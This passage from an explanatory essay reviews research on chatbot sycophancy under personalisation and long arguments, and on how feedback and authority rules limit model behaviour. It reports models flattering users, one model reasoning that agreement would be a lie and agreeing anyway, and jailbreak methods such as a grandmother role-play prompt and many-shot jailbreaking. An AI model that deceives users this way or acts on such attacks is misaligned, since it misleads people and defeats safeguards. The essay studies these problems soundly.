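The eight models tested tended to give in under pressure, or became cold when told to put accuracy first. A test that treats all sympathy as flattery would score those cold replies higher. The manager's chatbot can tell her that the email was unfair to Mr Osei and still acknowledge that a week's wait for a plumber was maddening.

### Thirty-eight people and two weeks of conversation

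Jain and colleagues wanted to know whether models become more sycophantic once they have read a person's conversations. They had 38 American students spend two weeks asking GPT 4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask a chatbot. Each student had one continuous conversation, with 90 messages on average.

Five models then answered ten questions about personal conflicts, each ending with something like "Was I wrong?" The questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and the forum had decided that the person was in the wrong in all ten cases. Following *ELEPHANT* (2025), an earlier test of sycophancy, the researchers counted an answer as sycophantic only if it suggested no wrongdoing. GPT-4o classified the answers, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5 per cent of the time.

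Each model answered without any context and with three kinds of context:

- unrelated synthetic conversations, as long as the student's own;
- the student's real conversation;
- a memory profile condensed from that conversation, with an instruction to personalise the answer.

The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with real conversation | Change with memory profile |
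|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Some of these increases had nothing to do with the student. The synthetic conversations raised the rate by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. For GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini, that was about as much as the real conversation raised it.

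The memory profile had a much larger effect on three models, but it came with the instruction to personalise. The researchers suspect that such instructions matter more than the information about the user. Condensing a conversation may also increase sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested models on questions about which users had earlier expressed a misconception. Models were more sycophantic with memory systems than with the full chat history, and the step that extracts the memories contributed substantially. The paper proposes including the assistant's side of the conversation as one remedy. Otherwise, a note might record what a user believes but omit the assistant's correction.

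The participants were all students, two weeks is a short time, and commercial memory systems may work differently from the simple one in the study, all of which limit how far these numbers apply. Because the regression has separate terms for men and for liberals, the changes in the table strictly describe only the eight participants who were neither. Jain and colleagues found no significant differences by gender or politics, but 38 people are too few to rule them out. For Llama, they also had to drop 38 per cent of the real conversations because the model produced nonsense after reading them.

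The forum's verdicts are a weaker standard than they seem, because ChatGPT rewrote the posts as more general scenarios and may have removed details that had led the forum to side against the writer. Losing those details could raise all the rates in the table's first column, but it wouldn't explain why a profile raised them further.

The test of viewpoint mirroring covered only Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini. Each participant read two short explanations of a government policy on each of ten political topics. The model had written one with the participant's conversation in its context and the other without it. Participants rated how closely each explanation reflected their own views, from 1 to 4.

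The conversation by itself made no significant difference, but it mattered when the model could correctly describe the participant's politics. GPT 4.1 Mini's descriptions were at least somewhat accurate for 71 per cent of participants, and Claude's for 45 per cent. Explanations scored about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.24 higher for GPT 4.1 Mini when the model had a very accurate picture of the participant's politics than when it had inferred nothing. A model therefore needs information about a person to mirror their viewpoint, but not to reassure them.

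### The person's profile or the conversation?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated these influences more carefully, using 953 synthetic people. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a doubtful claim by one of these people, and tested 14 models on every message under 13 conditions. They measured *inappropriate agreement*, which means failing to challenge a claim that needs correction. Without any context, the average rate was about 22 per cent.

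| What the model read before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| The person's own profile | +7.0 |
| Somebody else's profile | +0.3 (not significant) |
| A long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.5 |
| The person's own long conversation | +1.7 |
| Somebody else's long conversation | +2.2 |
| The person's own profile, then the technical conversation | +2.4 |
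| The person's own profile, then their own conversation | +3.5 |

A profile had a clear effect only if it belonged to the person asking, but it made little difference whose conversation the model had read. When the person's conversation was mixed with technical material and made up only about a tenth of the text, the rate still rose by 2.4 points. Information about the person seems to give the model something to agree with, and personal conversation of any kind also seems to make it slightly more agreeable. The study doesn't show how either effect works inside the model.

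The comparison between profiles has a weakness. The researchers wrote each message to suit one person and took the mismatched profile from someone as different as possible, so the mismatched profile probably had little bearing on the message's subject. Models may agree more when a profile is relevant to the claim, whoever it describes. Testing a profile of a different person with the same opinions would help settle this.

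Profiles of people who dislike being contradicted raised agreement only slightly more than other profiles did, so the person's wish for agreement explains little of the effect. Pulipaka and colleagues describe three other ways a stored memory can lead to flattery. The model may repeat a strong belief recorded in the memory, affirm how the person sees themselves, or defer to their claimed expertise. For instance, if the notes call the manager an expert on tenancy law, the chatbot may accept the manager's mistake about notice periods.

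The profile raised agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. The effects would probably be smaller for real people, who reveal their opinions less clearly than synthetic people do. The models ran with reasoning switched off, so the results don't show whether reasoning would help.

### Twenty-five turns of disagreement

A long conversation also gives a user time to argue. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a user who was confidently wrong and kept arguing for up to 25 turns. Half the questions rested on a factual mistake and half on a stereotype. The table shows how often two of the tested models ended up endorsing the mistaken claim.

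| | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, factual mistakes | 51% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, factual mistakes | 25% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, stereotypes | 41% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, stereotypes | 0% | 20% |

The factual figures include a few questions that the models got wrong from the start. Each conversation ended when the model gave in, so the totals could only rise. On the factual questions, Terra gave in 45 times in the first ten turns and 20 times in the next fifteen, so its chance of giving in on any one turn fell as the argument went on. For this model, long arguments seem to do damage because they offer more chances to give in.

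In models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the right answer in 50 to 89 per cent of the failed turns they analysed, so ignorance doesn't explain most of the failures. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weighing them. On turn 12, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and that it would add a correction, but its reply agreed with the user and didn't correct the claim.

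Few real users would argue for 25 turns. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) also found more sycophancy in medical conversations with several turns than in those with only one, but the rates were much lower, at 7.0 and 2.5 per cent of replies respectively.

These failures are the opposite of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure to accept hints from its maths teacher. Training a model to yield more readily might fix that problem and make these failures worse.

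### Five days of advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people come to like a chatbot more each day because it is learning what suits them. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. One had no personal information, another received summaries of the previous days' conversations, and the third received a summary of a long survey the person had filled in beforehand.

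In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and rated it as more competent and useful. Personalisation made no significant difference to any of these changes. Approval can therefore grow without adaptation, so it is not proof of learning. The researchers attribute the changes to repeated exposure. But the study had no group without a chatbot, and the topic changed every day, so the topics or the daily questionnaires may also have contributed.

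Personalisation did have some effects:

- On the first day, people with either personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice. The survey group then caught up.
- The number of personal details people revealed rose faster with the chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, although they didn't report more intimate conversations than the other groups.
- After five days, people in the survey group were more comfortable asking human experts for advice than those whose chatbot had no personal information. In the other two groups, comfort with asking other people had fallen.
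- Both personalised groups were less ready than the third group to agree that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable.

The result about experts remained significant after a correction for testing many outcomes. The other three came from exploratory analyses without such a correction. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may at first resent advice from a chatbot that seems to know them. That can't fully explain the first day, because the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet. Its instructions differed from the unpersonalised chatbot's, which may be the real cause.

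The study didn't measure sycophancy, so it can't show whether flattery contributed to people's growing approval. It does show that personalisation doesn't necessarily make people more attached to a chatbot, at least over five days.

### Would the answer change if someone else had asked?

A chatbot may reply differently to the manager than to somebody else, for good reasons or bad ones. One way to tell which is to imagine another person who had done the same thing in the same circumstances, and ask which parts of the reply should stay the same.

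| Request | What can depend on who asks | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| "Write a notice about the lift" | Length and tone | The date of the repair |
| "Which flat should I rent?" | The recommendation, because priorities differ | The rents and travel times |
| "Explain rent control" | Which points need more explanation | Whether it includes evidence against the reader's view |
| "Was I wrong to send that email?" | How gently it answers | Whether the email was wrong |

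The circumstances have to match because notes about a person can contain relevant facts. If the chatbot's notes record that Mr Osei had agreed to the email, the chatbot should judge the email differently, as it would have to for any other sender in the same circumstances.

Researchers can run this test by editing a profile. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, did so with questions that a model could answer without knowing anything about the user. When they changed the profile so that the user favoured the opposite side, 94.8 per cent of the responses switched sides too. Such a switch may be right when the question is which flat to rent, but when it is whether rent control reduces the supply of housing, the chatbot is telling people what they already believe.

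But a model that flatters everyone can pass the test. Wang, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 questions that had drawn sycophantic answers and tried each under 20 kinds of personalisation. They traced the flattery to a specific profile in only 5.5 per cent of cases, and to a general tendency to flatter in 57.8 per cent. In the study of 38 students, a memory profile didn't make GPT 5.1's answers significantly more sycophantic, but even without one the model found no fault in 41 per cent of the cases where the forum had found some.

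*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes *moral sycophancy*, in which a model supports whichever party to a conflict is asking. Presenting the same conflict from each side can reveal this kind of flattery. If the chatbot tells the manager that her email was fine and tells Mr Osei that it was wrong, it has falsely reassured at least one of them. This comparison doesn't require a verdict from Reddit, whose users aren't a representative sample.

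Telling a model to consider, before answering, whether it needs the personal information only partly helps. When Wang, Wu and colleagues tried this, GPT-5.4 mini's score for resisting sycophancy rose from 20 to 48 out of 100, while irrelevant mentions of the user disappeared. It is apparently easier to stop a model from mentioning a user's profile than to stop it from slanting its answers to suit that profile.

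A chatbot could instead draft its judgment without the profile and use the profile only to decide how to phrase that judgment. The manager would get the same verdict on her email as any other sender, in the short, warm form she likes. Jain and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which a model detects sycophancy by comparing its reply with one written without context. But the verdict would be only as honest as the model's ordinary answers, and without context GPT 4.1 Mini found no fault in 73 per cent of the forum's cases.

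## What should live feedback be allowed to change?

Feedback can teach bad habits other than flattery. The manager's chatbot learned from one remark that notices in her building don't name tenants, and it could learn the opposite from another. Suppose several residents fall behind with the service charge, and she asks for a notice on the stairs that lists them, adding, "We always name people who owe money." Mr Osei is on the list but can't object, because he isn't part of the conversation.

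### Does learning from context make a model unsafe?

Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, argues that the ability to learn from context makes language models inherently hard to align. He is mainly concerned with people who write prompts to get harmful answers on purpose. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers make a chatbot safer by training its weights further and by putting hidden instructions at the start of its context. The training makes harmful behaviour less likely without erasing the ability, and the instructions work only because the model learns from context.
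2. In-context learning resembles a temporary round of fine-tuning. In an experiment he cites, real fine-tuning on 100 harmful questions and answers led a model to give harmful answers to over 99 per cent of new test questions. Harmful examples in a prompt should have a similar effect, and he cites a study in which a few were enough.
3. An attacker may not even need examples. Models learn from text by many kinds of speaker, and an instruction can call up one who ignores the rules.
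4. Developers want models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and an attacker can set these aims against one another. One prompt asked the model to play the user's dead grandmother, who used to recite the steps for making napalm at bedtime. Comforting a grieving user then seemed to require the recipe.
5. Developers therefore can't remove the weakness without badly damaging what makes the models useful.

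The comparison with fine-tuning is the least well-supported step, because much of the evidence comes from small networks, as Millière acknowledges. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that enough text can outweigh training. The formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to personas has this property. In the earlier example, the new behaviour became as likely as not after 16 examples. If b, which sets how unlikely the behaviour is at the start, is −8 instead of −4, it takes 64 examples. Training that only makes the behaviour less likely at the start therefore delays the change, and longer contexts leave room for more examples.

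Later evidence supports this part of the argument. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere filled the context with up to 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. As the number of exchanges grew, models became more likely to comply with harmful requests themselves. Standard safety training raised the number of exchanges needed, but the attack still worked when the context was long enough.

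The last step is weaker because a model could learn readily about some things and hardly at all about others. If each harmful example had no effect, adding more would have no effect either, and the model could still learn to write short notices. Actual models are already uneven in this way. In the SPINE test, GPT-5.6 Terra gave in far less often on stereotypes than on factual mistakes.

Developers can also put a check outside the model. In 2025, Anthropic reported on separate classifiers that screen what goes into a chatbot and what comes out. In an automated test, the classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent, while refusals in ordinary use rose by only 0.38 percentage points. These results suggest that a chatbot can be made safer without becoming much less useful, although a few people still got past a version of the classifiers in a public challenge.

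These defences depend on recognising harm, so attackers disguise harmful requests, for example as bedtime stories. The manager doesn't disguise her request, but a filter for weapons recipes won't catch a list of tenants who owe money. She probably sees nothing wrong with it. For cases like hers, a developer has to decide whose wishes the chatbot should follow.

### Whose wishes should set the limits?

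Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues have proposed that models adapt to each person within bounds. Governments would set limits for everyone, companies could add their own, and users could shape the model freely within them. The manager could get her list unless the bounds protected people's financial details. This approach protects outsiders only from harms that whoever set the bounds foresaw, but it leaves users a great deal of freedom and doesn't make them justify harmless tastes.

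Supporters of *pluralistic alignment* want models to represent many groups. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) distinguishes models that present several reasonable answers, models that can adopt a particular viewpoint on request, and models whose answers vary as much as the population's do. Each could help someone who asks whether landlords should publish debts. All three suit the staircase less well, because only one notice goes up. If 30 per cent of residents favour naming debtors, a chatbot that reproduced the spread of opinion would name them in three notices out of ten, and few residents would be satisfied.

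Pluralism also requires choosing which groups to consult. Sorensen sorted people by the values that seemed to underlie their judgments, and these clusters predicted further judgments far better than the same number of demographic groups did. A developer who consults the right mix of ages and ethnicities could still miss the people who object most to public shaming.

Hadfield and her co-authors think a model should be able to learn the norms a community enforces. This ability protected Mr Osei when his pipe burst, because the chatbot had learned a rule that existed for the tenants' benefit. It could expose him now if the neighbours approve of the list and mock anyone who complains. People who can't impose sanctions have little influence on such norms. But a chatbot can learn that a building's residents shame debtors without helping to shame them.

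The remaining option is one fixed set of values for everybody. Mr Osei's protection would then be the same in every building, however persuasive the manager was. But somebody has to choose the values, and customs differ. Norway, for example, lets people look up one another's taxable income, which many other countries treat as private. Millière discusses a "minimalist" version, which he takes from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. It needs only a few widely accepted norms that rule out clearly unsafe behaviour.

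A minimal set of protections leaves most behaviour open, so it is compatible with the other approaches. A developer could fix those few protections for everyone, let communities settle their own conventions and let individuals choose their style. The hard part is deciding who should control which behaviour.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic let users change

The Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) published rules for its models, sorts instructions by level of authority. A rule's level determines what can override it.

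| Level | What can override a rule at this level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nothing in a conversation | No hateful content about protected groups |
| System | OpenAI's own messages to the model | Obey local law |
| Developer | Explicit instructions from the business that built the product | Inform people about medical matters without giving a definitive diagnosis |
| User | Explicit instructions from the user or that business | Be truthful and objective |
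| Guideline | Hints as well as instructions, including the user's history | Tone and style |

OpenAI promises that personalisation in its own consumer products will never override anything above the guideline level. An edit or a thumbs-down can therefore change the model's tone, but only an explicit instruction can change how it handles facts. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that truthfulness and objectivity shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes". An explicit request for a different factual stance at least makes the change visible.

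These levels come from the October 2025 version of the rules, which OpenAI revised in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention additions about teenagers and false premises in those updates, but no change to the levels.

One of OpenAI's examples shows how the levels work. A user wants an advert for a flatmate in Brooklyn, "someone fun and active", and adds "No white people." The model should write the advert, leave out the racial exclusion and explain why. If the user adds "No parents" instead, it should comply. The ban on demeaning protected groups is a root rule, so even a long history of similar adverts wouldn't permit the model to include the racial exclusion.

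Anthropic relies more on judgment. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Businesses can adjust Claude's other default behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust it within the business's limits, but a business can't remove some user protections. Claude should also consider people outside the conversation. Racial exclusion in a flatmate advert isn't on the list, so Claude has to weigh the user's freedom to choose a flatmate against fair treatment and the law. Claude should presumably leave out the exclusion, as OpenAI's model should, and accept "No parents".

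The answer might change if the manager wanted to rent out a whole flat. In the United States, landlords generally can't turn away families with children. OpenAI's system-level rule about the law would then apply to "No parents", and Claude would have to give the law more weight.

The list of debtors is a harder case for OpenAI's rules. A root rule stops the model from supplying private information about people, but another lets it rework sensitive material that the user has provided. OpenAI's example of permitted rework is extracting names and phone numbers from an alumni directory. The manager already has the tenants' names, so the model might well write her notice. The model could use its judgment to spot the problem even though no rule mentions it, but she could keep giving it reasons until one persuaded it.

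Both documents describe how models are meant to behave, but models don't always comply. In tests covering the whole Model Spec, OpenAI found that GPT-4o complied 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent. These averages don't measure how often personalisation changes something it shouldn't.

OpenAI has the most power over the rules in its Model Spec. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which discusses an earlier version, that whoever holds the top level can change the rules below it. In September 2025, OpenAI moved its root rules above its own system messages, so it can't override them during a conversation. It can still rewrite them between versions, and it uses public comments when it does. Users can therefore influence a root rule, but only slowly and with OpenAI's agreement.

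### A graded rule

OpenAI's levels depend mainly on who gives an instruction and how explicit it is. They don't account for how many people agree with it, because an ordinary chat has only one user. A chatbot that serves a whole building needs a rule that also takes agreement into account. The rule below is an invented example, not any company's policy, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| What the feedback would change | What the change requires | Example |
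|---|---|---|
| Style | One correction | "Keep it short" |
| A shared convention | Agreement from several independent people | "You can post here after ten at night" |
| A factual claim | Evidence | "The lift has passed its inspection" |
| A protection for other people | Live feedback can't change it | "List everyone who owes money" |

If a remark would change two of these things at once, the stricter requirement applies.

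**Style.** Simulated users needed about a third fewer corrections when an assistant kept notes on how they liked it to behave. A person can also usually reverse a stylistic mistake in seconds. In an example from OpenAI, a shop's chatbot reads a customer's stored preferences. The preferences include ending every reply by thanking the customer for shopping there and granting any shipping discount the customer asks for. The shop has told the chatbot to use the preferences only for style, so it should thank the customer and refuse the discount.

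It is hard to decide whether feedback should be allowed to change a text's style when the change also removes information. If a user asks for a shorter notice about a broken lift and the chatbot cuts the caretaker's number, somebody who can't manage the stairs may not know whom to ring. If a user asks for a more upbeat description of a damp flat, the chatbot could make the flat sound dry. The chatbot should therefore check whether readers would still learn what they need to know.

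**Shared conventions.** Suppose a resident tells the building's chatbot that it can post in the group chat after ten at night. The chatbot starts with a probability of 0.3 that the building accepts late messages. A randomly chosen resident would say yes with probability 0.8 if the building accepts them and 0.2 if it doesn't, so each independent yes multiplies the odds by four. The probability rises to 0.63 after one yes, 0.87 after two and 0.96 after three.

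If waking people is 20 times as bad as holding a message until morning, the chatbot should post late only when the probability is above 20/21 ≈ 0.95. It therefore needs three people to agree, and if a fourth said no, the probability would fall back to 0.87. But it can stop posting late when just one person says to, because an unnecessary wait does so little harm. For the same reason, it could leave tenants' names out of notices as soon as the manager mentioned it.

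The calculation fails if the three people share a flat or if one person is using three accounts. Residents who never use the chat still have no say. Some decisions don't need a vote, since the manager can choose the format of her own notices. Agreement shows only that a convention exists, so the fact that ten neighbours want debtors named doesn't make it fair to Mr Osei.

**Factual claims.** In SPINE, models often gave in to a user who was wrong but persistent. A chatbot that checks each message for new information would have less reason to give in when the user keeps repeating the same claim.

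The chatbot has to accept what people report from experience as evidence, or it would be useless. If the manager writes that a pipe has burst, it shouldn't ask for a photograph. But it should ask for the inspection certificate before accepting that the lift is safe, because an engineer has to establish that and a mistake could injure someone. Certificates can be forged, however, and a model that demands too much proof will reject good corrections, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when it stuck to its wrong answer in maths. This requirement is also stricter than OpenAI's. The manager could still ask for a story about a lift that never fails, but the chatbot would not put a false inspection date on a notice that residents rely on, whatever the instructions.

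**Protections for others.** Mr Osei can't correct a conversation he doesn't know about, so its feedback will tend to favour the people who take part. Somebody may also get hurt before a model learns a protection from feedback. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) studied this with simulated agents and 50 actions that people had scored for morality. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent chose one of ten randomly selected actions and learned from a slightly noisy version of that action's score. The researchers counted every choice that scored below 50 out of 100.

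Agents did less harm and learned faster when they judged the similarity of actions more like people do. For instance, an agent penalized for stealing sweets should infer that other thefts are wrong too. This reduces the number of harmful choices, but an agent that starts with no protections still has to learn some of them through harmful mistakes. Developers can avoid this by building in the most important protections beforehand.

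Whether a protection applies depends on the facts. If Mr Osei has agreed to let the notice name him, naming him doesn't breach his privacy. So someone who can't argue the chatbot out of the rule can instead lie and say he agreed. When the stakes are high, the chatbot should get consent from Mr Osei himself.

Fixed protections can also be badly chosen. A ban on naming tenants would stop the chatbot from addressing a letter to one. Letting people add protections through live feedback, but never remove them, would also cause problems. A resident whose music keeps the building awake could ask the chatbot never to mention complaints about him. This would protect him but harm his neighbours, so the chatbot shouldn't agree to it just because he asked.
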